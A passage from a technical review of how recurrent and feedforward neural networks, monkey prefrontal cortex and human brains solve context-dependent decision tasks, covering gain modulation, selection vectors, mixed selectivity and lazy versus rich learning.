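Gains of 0.8 and 0.1 are easy to produce. The average slope of the hyperbolic tangent is about 0.80 when the currents in a group are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.55, and about 0.10 when the standard deviation is 8. The cue therefore needs strong weights of both signs onto the group it silences and weak weights onto the other.

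With the threshold function $[x]_+$, by contrast, the average slope is the share of neurons above threshold. Widening a distribution of inputs centred on zero leaves that share at one half, so the cue has to move the centre to change the gain. It lowers a group's gain by inhibiting the group. With a standard deviation of 1, a centre at +0.84 puts 80 percent of the neurons above threshold, and a centre at −1.28 puts 10 percent above it.

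A gain of 0.1 still lets some irrelevant evidence through. Mante and colleagues tested their trained network on evidence with strengths between 0.03 and 0.50. In the two-group example, relevant evidence of 0.03 against irrelevant evidence of 0.50 gives 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.50 = −0.026, which favours the wrong answer. To get every such trial right, the coupling for relevant evidence must be at least 17 times the coupling for irrelevant evidence, so the gains must differ by more than they do here.

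The feedback must also stay at 1 when the context changes. If $n$ and $m$ have the same overlap $\omega$ in both groups, the feedback is ½ × (0.8 + 0.1) × $\omega$ = 0.45$\omega$ in either context, which equals 1 when $\omega$ ≈ 2.22. The network can then accumulate evidence equally well whichever input it is using.

### Silencing one group

The mechanism leads to specific predictions about damage, which Dubreuil and colleagues propose testing with inactivation experiments. In the worked example, silencing group 1 removes input A in both contexts.

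| Network | A in context A | B in context A | A in context B | B in context B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two groups, group 1 silenced | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

In context B, the remaining feedback is ½ × 0.8 × 2.22 = 0.89. Evidence leaks away with a time constant of $\tau$/(1 − 0.89), or about 0.9 seconds if $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, so the network still does fairly well on a stimulus that lasts less than a second. In context A, the feedback falls to 0.11 and the time constant to about 0.11 seconds, so the network has almost no memory, and the only evidence reaching it is irrelevant to the task. Silencing group 2 would reverse the effects on the two contexts. A random half of the neurons contains equal parts of both groups, so silencing it would halve every coupling and impair performance equally in both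 contexts.

The predictions depend on which solution training produces. In the network with three working groups, each group controlled one of the three couplings that matter in the equation for $\kappa$, which are those for input A, input B, and the feedback of $\kappa$ on itself. Because the feedback has its own group, the cue can change the gains of the two evidence groups without disturbing the memory. Silencing an evidence group should then disable one context, as before. Silencing the feedback group should disable both, because $\kappa$ would decay within about $\tau$ whichever evidence came in. Finding that a set of neurons matters in both contexts therefore would not show that the network lacks groups.

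### A stimulus that changes the feedback

The delayed match-to-sample task has no context cue, but the same formula applies. The rank-two network has two internal variables, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, and four feedback couplings, because each variable can act on itself and on the other. Each coupling is again a sum, over groups, of the group's share times its overlap times its gain.

In the network that Dubreuil and colleagues analyzed, stimulus A changed the gain of one group (3,050 of the 4,096 neurons) and barely changed the gain of the other. $\kappa_2$ therefore had a negative effect on $\kappa_1$ only while A was on. During that time, a cycle replaced the two stable states, as it did under stimulus B in Valente's thesis.

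Adding gains to Valente's example of two equal groups with opposite overlaps shows how fast the cycle runs. Let the overlap of $n_1$ and $m_2$ be +2 in one group and −2 in the other. With a gain of 0.8 in both, the contributions cancel, but if stimulus A lowers the first group's gain to 0.1, the coupling from $\kappa_2$ to $\kappa_1$ becomes ½ × (2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.8) = −0.7. Suppose also that $\kappa_1$ acts on $\kappa_2$ with a coupling of +0.7 and that each variable's feedback on itself cancels its leak. Then a positive $\kappa_1$ raises $\kappa_2$, a positive $\kappa_2$ lowers $\kappa_1$, and the pair circles the origin. One turn takes 2π$\tau$/0.7, or about 900 milliseconds when $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds. Half a turn, enough to reach the opposite side, takes about 450 milliseconds, close to the 500 milliseconds each stimulus lasted. The solution relies on a fixed stimulus duration because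 a stimulus twice as long would carry the activity back to where it started.

### The selection vector in monkeys and in a trained network

Nine years before the 2022 version of that study, Mante and colleagues explained the context-dependent task without dividing neurons into groups. They recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit sites, where the electrode picks up several neurons at once, in and around the frontal eye field. This part of the prefrontal cortex helps select and produce eye movements, which the two monkeys used to report their choices. Most of the recordings came from separate sessions, and the researchers pooled them into one population.

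The researchers fitted each unit's firing rate with a weighted sum of choice, motion, colour and context. Some units responded to only one of these variables, but they lay at one end of a continuum that included nearly every combination, rather than forming a separate cluster. The researchers then found a direction in the population's activity for each variable. As a monkey accumulated evidence, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion evidence pushed it sideways along the motion direction, and colour evidence did the same along the colour direction.

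The choice direction was nearly the same in both contexts, and so were the input directions. An irrelevant feature moved the activity almost as far along its input direction as a relevant one did. Strong motion in the colour context moved the activity further along the motion direction than intermediate motion did in the motion context, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices. These findings count against three simpler explanations: that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, that the cue rotates the input directions, and that it rotates the choice direction. The evidence was clear for motion in both monkeys but for colour in only one. In the other monkey, colour signals looked much like choice signals, so early filtering of colour remained possible.

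Mante and colleagues analysed their trained network to find a mechanism that fitted. With the evidence switched off, the activity could rest at any of a row of points that formed a line along the choice direction, and each context had its own line. Accumulating evidence moved the activity along the line. A brief pulse of either input also moved it along the line at first, by about the same amount in both contexts. If the pulse was relevant in that context, the activity then relaxed back to the line further along in the same direction. If the pulse was irrelevant, the activity returned to about where it had started.

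In a two-dimensional example, the line runs along (1, 0), input A pushes the activity by (1, 1), and input B pushes it by (1, −1). Both pushes move the activity the same distance, 1, along the line. In context A, activity off the line relaxes along (1, −1). It moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which doubles the effect of input A, and from (1, −1) to (0, 0), so input B has no lasting effect. In context B, activity relaxes along (1, 1), so input B's effect doubles and input A's disappears. The line is the same in both contexts, but the *selection vector*, the direction perpendicular to the relaxation, turns from (1, 1) in context A to (1, −1) in context B. The final movement along the line depends only on how far the input points along this vector.

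The rank-one network has a selection vector too, and it follows directly from the equations. For small disturbances around a resting state, the activity returns to the line along directions perpendicular to the vector with entries

$$s_i = n_i\,\phi'(x_i),$$

provided that the feedback cancels the leak. The line runs along $m$, which does not depend on context. The product of $s$ with the weights of input A, divided by $N$, is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\phi'(x_i)\,a_i$, which is the effective coupling of input A. Turning the selection vector and changing the couplings are thus the same operation. In the two-group example, the entries of $s$ are $0.8\,n_i$ in group 1 and $0.1\,n_i$ in group 2, and the cue exchanges the two factors. If $n$ is equally large in both groups and each neuron has its group's average gain, the selection vector turns by about 76 degrees when the context changes.

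To this extent, Mante and colleagues and Dubreuil and colleagues describe one mechanism at two levels. The selection vector summarizes how the cue changes the dynamics, and the gains explain how the connections make that change possible. When Dubreuil and colleagues plotted their rank-one network's activity as Mante and colleagues had plotted theirs, each input was still clearly visible along its own direction when it was irrelevant. The activity of a network with two groups can therefore look much like that of a population without them. This does not show that the monkeys' neurons have such groups, since the recordings revealed no clusters and contained no information about connections.

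In Mante and colleagues' network, activity stayed away from the choice direction for as long as the evidence was on, whereas in the monkeys it curved back to that direction before the dots disappeared. The researchers suggest that sensory input weakens once the animal has decided. Two more networks, one with a built-in pressure to decide quickly and one that moved rapidly towards a choice, also selected their inputs through a context-dependent selection vector.

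### Are irrelevant signals suppressed?

Other researchers have found a good deal of filtering in the same monkeys' recordings. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) models a large population of neurons with a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each node corresponds to a pattern of activity across all the neurons. The method fits these patterns and the connections between the nodes at the same time, and requires the circuit both to reproduce the population's activity and to perform the task.

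The researchers first applied the method to networks they had trained on the task, each with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons. In the fitted circuits, the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. Although the fitting used only activity, the inferred connections closely matched the network's real weights (a correlation of 0.89) when those weights were expressed in terms of the eight patterns.

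They also tested the circuit by intervening in the network. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should let colour affect decisions in the motion context. They made the same change in the full network by adding the outer product of two vectors to the recurrent matrix, and the network's choices then depended on colour. When they weakened the link between the red node and the right-choice node, the network chose right less often in the colour context, as expected from the circuit.

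The circuits fitted to 200 networks, each trained from different random starting weights, fell into three clusters. One was symmetric, while the other two favoured left or right evidence and compensated elsewhere. All three selected evidence in the same way, by inhibiting irrelevant sensory nodes.

Applied to the monkeys' recordings, the method again found patterns along which the response to an irrelevant feature shrank. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes and refitted the model, this suppression largely disappeared and the results resembled those of the earlier analyses. So the same data contain patterns that show the suppression and patterns that largely don't. Those with suppression explained more of the total variance, 11 and 7 percent in the two monkeys against 0.6 and 1.1 percent, although all four figures are small.

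The researchers returned to a trained network to find out which kind of pattern matters for behaviour. They found a pattern from which a linear decoder could read the strength of motion equally well in both contexts. Pushing the network's activity along this pattern barely changed its choices, whereas an equal push along the circuit's motion pattern clearly shifted them. The researchers could not push activity this way in the monkeys, so they compared correct trials with errors. On trials where the two features disagreed, the irrelevant feature was suppressed less when the monkey chose wrongly, as expected if suppression helps produce the right choice.

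The form of the model may account for part of the result. Each of the eight nodes has a threshold activation function and a fixed role, and by the XOR argument some node has to combine evidence and context nonlinearly. That leaves few places for context to act other than on the sensory nodes. Langdon and Engel obtained much more varied wiring when they fitted circuits to shuffled activity, which shows that the recordings constrained the connections. A circuit of another form, without suppression, might still fit as well.

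### One mechanism or several

Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in the dynamics of their 200 networks, and it pointed more towards the relevant input than the irrelevant one. They regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The two-group network supports this interpretation and shows why two analyses of the same activity can give different results. Suppose the weights of input A have a variance of 1 in both groups. An experimenter who reads input A from the firing rates using the weights $a$ obtains a signal proportional to the average gain over all neurons, which is 0.45 in both contexts. Reading the same rates through $n$, as the network does, gives 0.8 in context A and 0.1 in context B. Both measurements are correct, although the first shows no suppression of input A in context B and the second shows an eightfold reduction.

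Pellegrino and Chadwick instead measured how far the activity moves when the strength of an input changes slightly. In their network trained on this task, the activity occupied a separate three-dimensional surface for each context. Over the course of a trial, the surface became compressed in the direction of the irrelevant evidence. The apparent strength of an irrelevant signal may therefore also depend on when it is measured.

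Researchers still disagree about where in the brain the selection happens. Mante and colleagues argue that the evidence arrives in prefrontal cortex at nearly full strength and the recurrent dynamics select from it. Alternatively, the input may change with context before the recurrent circuit processes it. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys, one with recurrent dynamics that changed with context and one with fixed dynamics and slightly different inputs in each context. Both models fitted the activity equally well. Prefrontal recordings may therefore not settle the question without recordings from the areas that supply the input, or experiments that disturb the circuit.

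The accounts also differ over whether neurons must form groups. Dubreuil and colleagues' account requires a relation among the weights that a single Gaussian cannot express but two groups can provide. Each node in Langdon and Engel's circuit is a pattern that may involve every neuron, so the circuit could exist with or without groups. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that prefrontal activity first accumulated evidence along a straight path and then began to rotate, and that these two phases did not come from distinct populations of neurons. This is evidence against separate groups for accumulation and rotation, but neurons could still be grouped by the context in which their gains rise.

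### Groups in networks trained by reward

Most of the networks described so far learned from a target output, whereas an animal gets only a reward for a correct choice. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of 250 neurons on the context-dependent task with each kind of feedback, and stopped training each network at 95 percent accuracy.

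The stimulus stayed on until the activity settled, for each of 44 by 44 combinations of evidence strengths in each context. Each neuron was then matched to the closest of four templates, based on the combinations and contexts in which it was active. One group of neurons was never active. A second responded when the relevant evidence was positive, a third when it was negative, and a fourth to any evidence other than zero. Neurons in the positive and negative groups excited others in their own group and inhibited the opposing group, so one group tended to suppress the other. In reward-trained networks, accuracy rose above 50 percent at the same point in training as these two groups appeared, along with two stable states, one for each answer.

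Networks trained with reward and networks trained on targets both contained positive and negative groups. These groups were about equal in size after training with reward, but usually uneven after training on targets. Reward-trained networks also settled into an oscillation more often while the stimulus was on, especially when the evidence was weak. This happened more often still when their starting weights were spread more widely. Networks trained on targets nearly always settled into a steady state, whatever the spread.

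The positive and negative groups divide neurons by the answer they favour, while the two populations in the rank-one network that Dubreuil and colleagues describe divide them by the input they pass on. When firing rates cannot fall below zero, one neuron cannot easily signal both signs of the evidence, so a network may well form positive and negative groups even on a fixed mapping. The template method also assigns every neuron to one of four classes, so it would produce groups even from a continuous cloud of neurons. The closest match to the gating populations is within the fourth class, where Kononov and colleagues found separate sets of neurons with opposite stimulus preferences, which they suggest may route information according to context. The experiment bears more directly on the rival explanation of structure, because the task and architecture were the same in both cases, so the difference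 in balance came from how the networks learned.

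## Learning one context-dependent task from large or small starting weights

The size of a network's starting weights, like its training method, can affect its structure even when the task stays the same. The effect of weight size in the context-dependent task complicates an older view of flexible behaviour. According to that view, an animal that must respond differently to the same stimulus does best with neurons that mix the task variables at random, because random mixtures let a simple readout learn almost any response.

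### How many splits a readout can make

A linear readout with a threshold sorts conditions into two classes, and some ways of sorting them are beyond it. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for the number it can produce, and credits earlier mathematicians with it. With $p$ conditions and $N$ adjustable weights, counting the threshold as a weight, the number of possible splits is

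$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The formula assumes that the conditions have no special alignment. For points in a plane, this means that no three lie on one line.

The proof in Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the points one at a time. When a new point arrives, every existing split survives, with the new point on one side of the boundary or the other. Sometimes the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing how it sorts the old ones. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so that split counts twice. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are $C(p,N-1)$ splits of this kind, and

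$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

The four combinations of stimulus and context are the corners of a square. A readout of the square has three weights, one for each axis and one for the threshold, and can make all eight splits of any three corners. In six of those eight, the dividing line can pass through the fourth corner, so a small shift puts that corner on either side. This gives 8 + 6 = 14 splits of the whole square. The other two of the eight separate the diagonally opposite corner from the fourth corner's two neighbours, and the fourth corner must then fall on the same side as its neighbours. The two missing splits group each corner with its diagonal opposite, which is the XOR problem with the classes labelled either way round. A fourth weight, for one more dimension of activity, brings the count to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

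The shortage gets worse as the number of conditions grows. When there are twice as many conditions as weights, the formula gives exactly half of all splits, which is why Cover puts the capacity of a readout at two patterns per weight. With 24 conditions, there are about 16.8 million splits. A readout with 12 weights can make half of them, and one with 8 weights can make at most 781,312, or less than 5 percent.

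### Random mixing in a model and in monkeys

Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) used random connections to supply the extra dimensions in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*. Their recurrent network represents each mental state, such as the current rule, as a stable pattern of activity that persists until an event moves the network to another pattern. They found that if the task's responses depend on context, the neurons in such a network must respond to combinations of events and mental states.

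For example, suppose a signal means the network must switch from rule A to rule B, or from B to A. A neuron that is active only under rule A should be active next if the rule is A and no signal comes, or if the rule is B and the signal comes. It should be silent in the other two cases. The network therefore has to solve the XOR problem again, this time just to keep track of the rule.

Neurons with random connections to the sensory inputs and to the rest of the network can solve the task. Suppose a neuron's rate is $[ps + qk]_+$, with random weights $p$ and $q$. Its response to the product $s \times k$ is its average rate when $s$ and $k$ agree minus its average rate when they differ, divided by two. This equals half the smaller of $|p|$ and $|q|$, positive if $p$ and $q$ have the same sign and negative otherwise. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, for example, the rates are 3 and 0 when $s$ and $k$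 agree and 1 and 0 when they differ, so the response to the product is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. Almost every random neuron therefore carries some of the missing signal, and the readout only has to give each neuron a weight with the right sign.

Rigotti and colleagues needed, on average, only three times as many randomly connected neurons as a network designed for the task would. The number of neurons grew in proportion to the number of events and mental states, as long as each neuron responded to a large share of the events.

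Miller and Fusi (2013) apply the same argument to tasks in which an animal learns which pictures go together, where a single neuron that mixes the two pictures nonlinearly is again enough. They also report that mixing in monkeys' prefrontal neurons greatly increases the number of tasks an animal could learn.

The analysis behind that statement covered 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in a row and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then judged whether a second sequence matched, and in others they looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

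The researchers trained linear readouts on many splits of the conditions and estimated dimensionality from the number of splits the readouts could learn. The estimate approached the maximum of 24 as they added neurons, including artificial ones with the same statistics once they had used all the recorded neurons. Simulated neurons that each followed one variable, with matching noise, gave fewer than eight dimensions. The test type and the identities of both objects could still be decoded from the population after the researchers removed each neuron's average preference for the variable being decoded.

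The dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes on the recall test. A decoder could still identify both objects on those trials, so the monkeys' brains evidently held the right information but combined it differently. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the mixing, since correct and wrong trials no longer differed in dimensionality once the researchers subtracted that part. The errors and the drop are only correlated, and lapses of attention, for example, could have caused both.

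### One network, two starting points

A code with as many dimensions as there are conditions suits any task on those conditions, so it reveals little about which task the network learned. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained on a context-dependent task must end up with such a code.

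Their network was feedforward, with no loops. It had 27 inputs, 100 hidden neurons with the activation function $[x]_+$, and one linear output. Twenty-five inputs carried a 5 × 5 image of a blurred blob, which could be at any of five horizontal and five vertical positions, and the other two inputs signalled the context. The network had to output a reward between −2 and +2, which depended only on the horizontal position in context A and only on the vertical position in context B. Trials from the two contexts came in random order.

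The researchers changed only the variance of the random starting weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons, from 0.01 to 3. The starting weights of the readout always had a variance of 0.01. For each input-weight variance, they trained 30 networks from different random weights.

A single hidden neuron with one input shows why the starting size matters. Let the input be 1, the input weight $v$, the readout weight $w$ and the target output 1, so the error is $e = 1 - wv$. Gradient descent in small steps changes $v$ in proportion to $we$ and $w$ in proportion to $ve$, so $v^2 - w^2$ stays constant during training. The typical weights from the experiment give the following.

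| Start | Input weight $v$ | Readout weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large (variance 3) | 1.73 → 1.81 | 0.10 → 0.55 |
| Small (variance 0.01) | 0.10 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 1.00 |

When the starting weights are large, the input weight changes by about 5 percent, and nearly all of the learning happens in the readout weight. When they are small, both weights grow tenfold. Learning is also slower from small weights, because the output initially grows at a rate proportional to $v^2 + w^2$, which is 3.01 for the large start and 0.02 for the small one.

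Machine learning researchers call the first kind of learning *lazy*, because training mostly adjusts the readout and leaves the internal code near its random start, and the second kind *rich*, because training reshapes the internal code to the task. The networks in Flesch and colleagues' experiment followed this pattern. The readout weights changed substantially at every setting, but the input weights changed much more, relative to their starting size, when the networks started with small weights. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than rich ones.

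Ostojic and Fusi attribute the difference in this experiment to the starting size of the output weights, but the researchers who ran it varied the input-to-hidden weights.

Rich networks were more robust than lazy ones. The researchers split the hidden activity into principal components, the independent directions that capture the most variation. Nine components accounted for 95 percent of the variance in lazy networks and six in rich ones. Lazy networks needed eight of their nine components to keep their accuracy, whereas rich networks needed only three of their six. Rich networks were also more robust to random noise added to the images.

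### Two geometries for the same task

To compare the codes, the researchers measured the distance between the hidden activity patterns for every pair of the 50 stimulus-context combinations. They then tested which of three idealized arrangements best reproduced those distances. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are the two positions of the blob, and the third coordinate marks the context.

| Arrangement | Context A ($x$ matters) | Context B ($y$ matters) |
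|---|---|---|
| Grid | $(x, y, 0)$ | $(x, y, 1)$ |
| Orthogonal | $(x, 0, 0)$ | $(0, y, 1)$ |
| Parallel | $(x, 0, 0)$ | $(y, 0, 1)$ |

In the grid arrangement, two blobs in context A with the same $x$ but with $y$ at −2 and +2 are 4 units apart. In the orthogonal and parallel arrangements they coincide, because $y$ is irrelevant in context A. To tell these two arrangements apart, we have to compare blobs from different contexts. A blob with $x = 2$ in context A and one with $y = 2$ in context B have the same relevant value, so they are 1 unit apart in the parallel arrangement but 3 units apart in the orthogonal one.

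The grid matched the lazy networks best, the orthogonal arrangement matched the rich networks best, and the parallel arrangement was the worst match overall. A lazy network's code largely keeps the geometry of its inputs, because random projections to many neurons roughly preserve distances. A rich network squeezes each context's stimuli almost onto a line along the relevant feature, with the two lines at right angles. The orthogonal arrangement has three independent directions ($x$, $y$ and context), the same as the number of components that rich networks needed to stay accurate.

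The difference between networks with small and large starting weights persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate. It also appeared in a deeper image-recognition network trained on pictures of trees. There, lazy learning left every layer general to both tasks, while rich learning produced a grid in the early layer, an orthogonal code in the intermediate layers and a parallel code in the deep layers. Adding a penalty on large weights pushed networks with large starting weights into the rich regime, so small starting weights are sufficient for the orthogonal code in this network but not necessary.

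### How separate neurons come to serve each context

The orthogonal geometry arose because different neurons were active in different contexts. In rich networks, up to about 60 percent of the hidden neurons were active in only one context, because the weights from the two context inputs had opposite signs for most of these neurons. A neuron with a positive weight from context A and a negative one from context B falls below threshold in context B, whatever the stimulus. If only the horizontal position reaches the neurons that are active in context A, the vertical position disappears from the code in that context. The activation function gates inputs in the same way in the rank-one recurrent networks of Dubreuil and colleagues, but here the gating also appears in the neurons' responses.

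Most of the other active neurons responded in both contexts. These tended to be neurons whose two context weights were both strongly positive before training. On their own, they supported a compromise, a single diagonal boundary that ignores the context.

Flesch and colleagues silenced each set of neurons in turn. Rich networks performed just as well without the neurons that responded in both contexts. Silencing the context-specific neurons reduced accuracy to about 70 percent, with errors on trials where the two contexts required different answers. Silencing the neurons for one context impaired performance only in that context. Dubreuil and colleagues predicted this pattern for recurrent networks with a separate group of neurons for each input, and the feedforward experiment shows that training can produce it.

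A brain that gave every task its own neurons would eventually run out of them, as Cashin-Garbutt (2022) points out in *Context-dependent neural codes*, an account of the research from one of the institutes involved.

### People learning to garden

The same researchers trained 32 people on a version of the task that used pictures of trees with five levels of leaf density and five levels of branch density. A coloured frame showed which of two gardens a tree was in. Leaf density determined whether a tree would thrive in one garden, and branch density determined it in the other. The participants had to learn these rules from the rewards and penalties they received for planting trees. Their accuracy rose from 64 percent in a first test to 88 percent in a later session in a brain scanner.

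Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect measure of the activity of many thousands of neurons. For each brain region, the researchers compared the distances between activity patterns with the distances in the arrangements they had used for the networks and in several control arrangements. In 31 participants, the orthogonal arrangement fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex. In early visual cortex, the patterns mostly followed branch density in both gardens.

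A second analysis supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a decoder to read a feature in the garden where it mattered, then tested it in the other garden. The decoder still worked in visual cortex, but not reliably in the other three regions. Participants with a more orthogonal code also drew cleaner boundaries between good and bad trees, with a rank correlation of 0.38 in the prefrontal region and 0.27 in the parietal region.

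The part of the activity that carried the task was low-dimensional, even though the activity as a whole was not. Accounting for 95 percent of the variance took 15 to 19 components in the frontal, parietal and cingulate regions, against 9 in visual cortex, which seems to contradict the match with rich networks. But this count can be misleading because measurement noise also adds components. When the researchers removed the weaker components step by step, the orthogonal arrangement remained detectable with only two left, and keeping more than six brought no benefit.

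We can't infer from a match with a rich network what the brain's connections were like before learning. Networks that started with large weights developed the same geometry when trained with the weight penalty, and Flesch and colleagues treat the starting variance as a way to generate different codes, not as a model of synapses. The participants learned one garden at a time, while the networks learned both contexts together. fMRI also can't show whether different neurons serve the two gardens or the same neurons serve both in different combinations.

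### The monkeys' recordings again

The researchers examined single neurons in recordings by Mante and colleagues from monkeys judging motion or colour. In monkey A, the orthogonal arrangement fitted best, and a decoder could read the relevant feature but could not reliably read the irrelevant one. About 65 percent of the responsive units were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task, with a strong bias towards colour. In monkey F, an arrangement based on colour alone fitted best, because its units responded only weakly to motion even when motion was relevant. The support for an orthogonal code in monkeys therefore comes mainly from monkey A.

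Mante and colleagues found that irrelevant evidence entered prefrontal cortex at almost full strength. Timing explains much of the difference between their result and that of Flesch and colleagues, who analysed activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. When Flesch and colleagues divided the trial into early, middle and late periods, the code was closer to a grid early on and became orthogonal later.

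They used a small recurrent circuit to show how this could happen. It has four classes of neurons, one for each of the two directions of motion and the two colours, and each neuron excites itself just enough to hold its activity. The cue applies inhibition of strength $w$ to the classes that carry the irrelevant feature. While a class is active, its activity grows at a rate equal to its evidence if its feature is relevant, or its evidence minus $w$ if it isn't.

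For example, let the evidence for both features be 0.5 and let $w$ be 0.2. After four time constants, the relevant class has reached 2.0 and the irrelevant one 1.2, so both features are clearly visible. When the stimulus ends, the relevant class holds its value, while the irrelevant one loses 0.2 per time constant and is almost gone after about five more. Irrelevant evidence weaker than 0.2 never registers. The researchers set these connections by hand, so the circuit shows that recurrent gating can produce the change from grid to orthogonal code, but not that training would produce this circuit.

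The monkeys that remembered sequences of objects had a high-dimensional code instead. Flesch and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much an animal gains from transferring what it has learned. Every tree was new but varied along the same two features, so a code organized by those features would help with unfamiliar trees. The sequence task reused a few unrelated objects, which left little to transfer. Instructions and the amount of training may matter too. Flesch and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they describe the relation between the two regimes and generalization as an open question.

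### Groups in the connections of both kinds of network

A lazy network solves the context-dependent task with hidden neurons that respond to random mixtures and form no groups. This appears to conflict with Dubreuil and colleagues' conclusion that a flexible mapping needs a non-random population structure. But they drew that conclusion from the network's connections, whereas the random mixtures are in its activity. Ostojic and Fusi resolve the conflict by comparing each neuron's input weights with its readout weight.

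Suppose the network receives features $a$ and $b$ and must output $a$ in context A and $b$ in context B. When neuron $i$ is above threshold, its rate is $p_i a + q_i b + c_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are random and fixed. Suppose also that the context cue alone determines whether the neuron is above threshold, and that training changes only the readout weights, which start at zero.

The first step of gradient descent changes each readout weight in proportion to the average, over trials, of the correct output times the neuron's rate. For a neuron active only in context A, the correct output is $a$ whenever the neuron is active. The average of $a(p_i a + q_i b + c_i)$ is $p_i$ times the variance of $a$ if $a$ and $b$ vary independently around zero, so the readout weight becomes proportional to $p_i$. The readout weight becomes proportional to $q_i$ for a neuron active only in context B, and to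 $p_i + q_i$ for one active in both contexts.

If the three kinds of neurons are equally common and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are independent with the same variance, the output after this step is proportional to $2a + b$ in context A and to $a + 2b$ in context B, so the relevant feature already has twice the weight of the irrelevant one. The unwanted part comes from the neurons active in both contexts, which contribute $a + b$ in either context. With further training, gradient descent from zero settles on the smallest readout weights that give the right output, and these neurons still contribute $(a+b)/3$. The neurons active only in context A contribute $(2a-b)/3$, which cancels the unwanted $b$ and brings the total to $a$. In context B, the neurons active only there contribute $(2b-a)/3$, and the total is $b$.

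The input weights have not changed, so the neurons still respond to random mixtures of $a$ and $b$. But the neurons active only in context A now have readout weights proportional to $2p_i - q_i$, which depend mainly on their input weights from feature $a$, and those active only in context B have readout weights that depend mainly on their input weights from feature $b$. Ostojic and Fusi find this relation between input and readout weights in both regimes. In the rich regime, training also changes the input weights, so each of these two populations becomes selective for its own feature and the remaining population shrinks. Groups then appear in the activity as well as in the connections.

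These relations between input and readout weights explain how a lazy network could fail the resampling test of Dubreuil and colleagues even though its activity is unstructured. Resampling the weights from a single Gaussian would average the two relations, so the new network would transmit both features in both contexts.

One silencing result fits this account less well. Ostojic and Fusi class the neurons outside the two populations as irrelevant to the task, so silencing the neurons active in both contexts should do little damage. Flesch and colleagues found that in lazy networks, silencing those neurons had about the same effect as silencing the context-specific ones. This may be partly because the neurons active in both contexts do contribute to the answer, as in the example. Without them, the output in context A would be $(2a-b)/3$, which has the wrong sign whenever $b$ has the same sign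 as $a$ and is more than twice as large. Large random weights from the image probably also push many neurons across threshold whatever the cue, so few neurons switch on and off with the cue alone. The relation between input and readout weights would then vary gradually across neurons, as in the earlier example where each output weight was the product of two input weights. The connections would still have non-random structure, but describing it as two subpopulations would be a simplification.

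### What carries over to recurrent networks

The comparison of large and small starting weights, including the measurements of speed, robustness and geometry, comes from feedforward networks. Researchers can similarly shift recurrent networks between lazy and rich learning, and have also done so on tasks with no context switch. For the context-dependent task, the evidence from recurrent networks is mainly about their connections.

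Ostojic and Fusi describe the same relation in low-rank networks, where the vector $n$ acts as a readout and its entries follow the weights of a different input in each of two populations. However, the researchers restricted the rank of those networks, whereas the resampling test gives ambiguous results in full-rank networks with strong random starting weights.

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* comes close to testing the lazy solution in a recurrent network. The researchers kept the network's random stimulus and readout weights fixed to imitate the mixed responses of neurons in auditory cortex, so training could not form groups by sorting neurons according to the stimulus weights they receive. The network still developed a non-random population structure. But training did change the recurrent and context weights, so the network's internal code was free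 to change.

Counting the mixed neurons in a trained recurrent network can overstate how much the network mixes different variables. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorts the mixed units of a network trained on the motion and colour task into four types, which together make up about two thirds of the network. Two of the types, 11.3 and 21.8 percent of the units, respond to both colours or to both directions of motion, so they mix only values of the same variable. Only 21.6 percent respond to both a rule and a stimulus. The examples given of this type respond to the colour cue and to colours, or to the motion cue and to motion. Gating would produce these pairings, whereas random mixing would pair the motion cue with colours as often as with motion.

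Recurrent networks trained in the same way can also learn different codes. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* used reinforcement learning to train multiple networks on a rule-based task with visual cues of different shapes and colours. The networks learned different geometries, and these differences were accompanied by differences in reaction time, as they were between the two monkeys in the study. Results from a single network or monkey are therefore weak evidence about which code a task produces.

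## Tasks with no context switch: how far learning reshapes the recurrent weights

A single Gaussian population can solve the fixed-mapping tasks that Dubreuil and colleagues tested, so these tasks do not require a network to form groups, though structure may still develop. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, built networks in which a single number, γ, sets how far training reshapes the recurrent weights. Learning is lazy when γ is close to zero and rich when γ is large. Their two main tasks are fixed mappings. In one the network has no input, and in the other each input always requires the same output.

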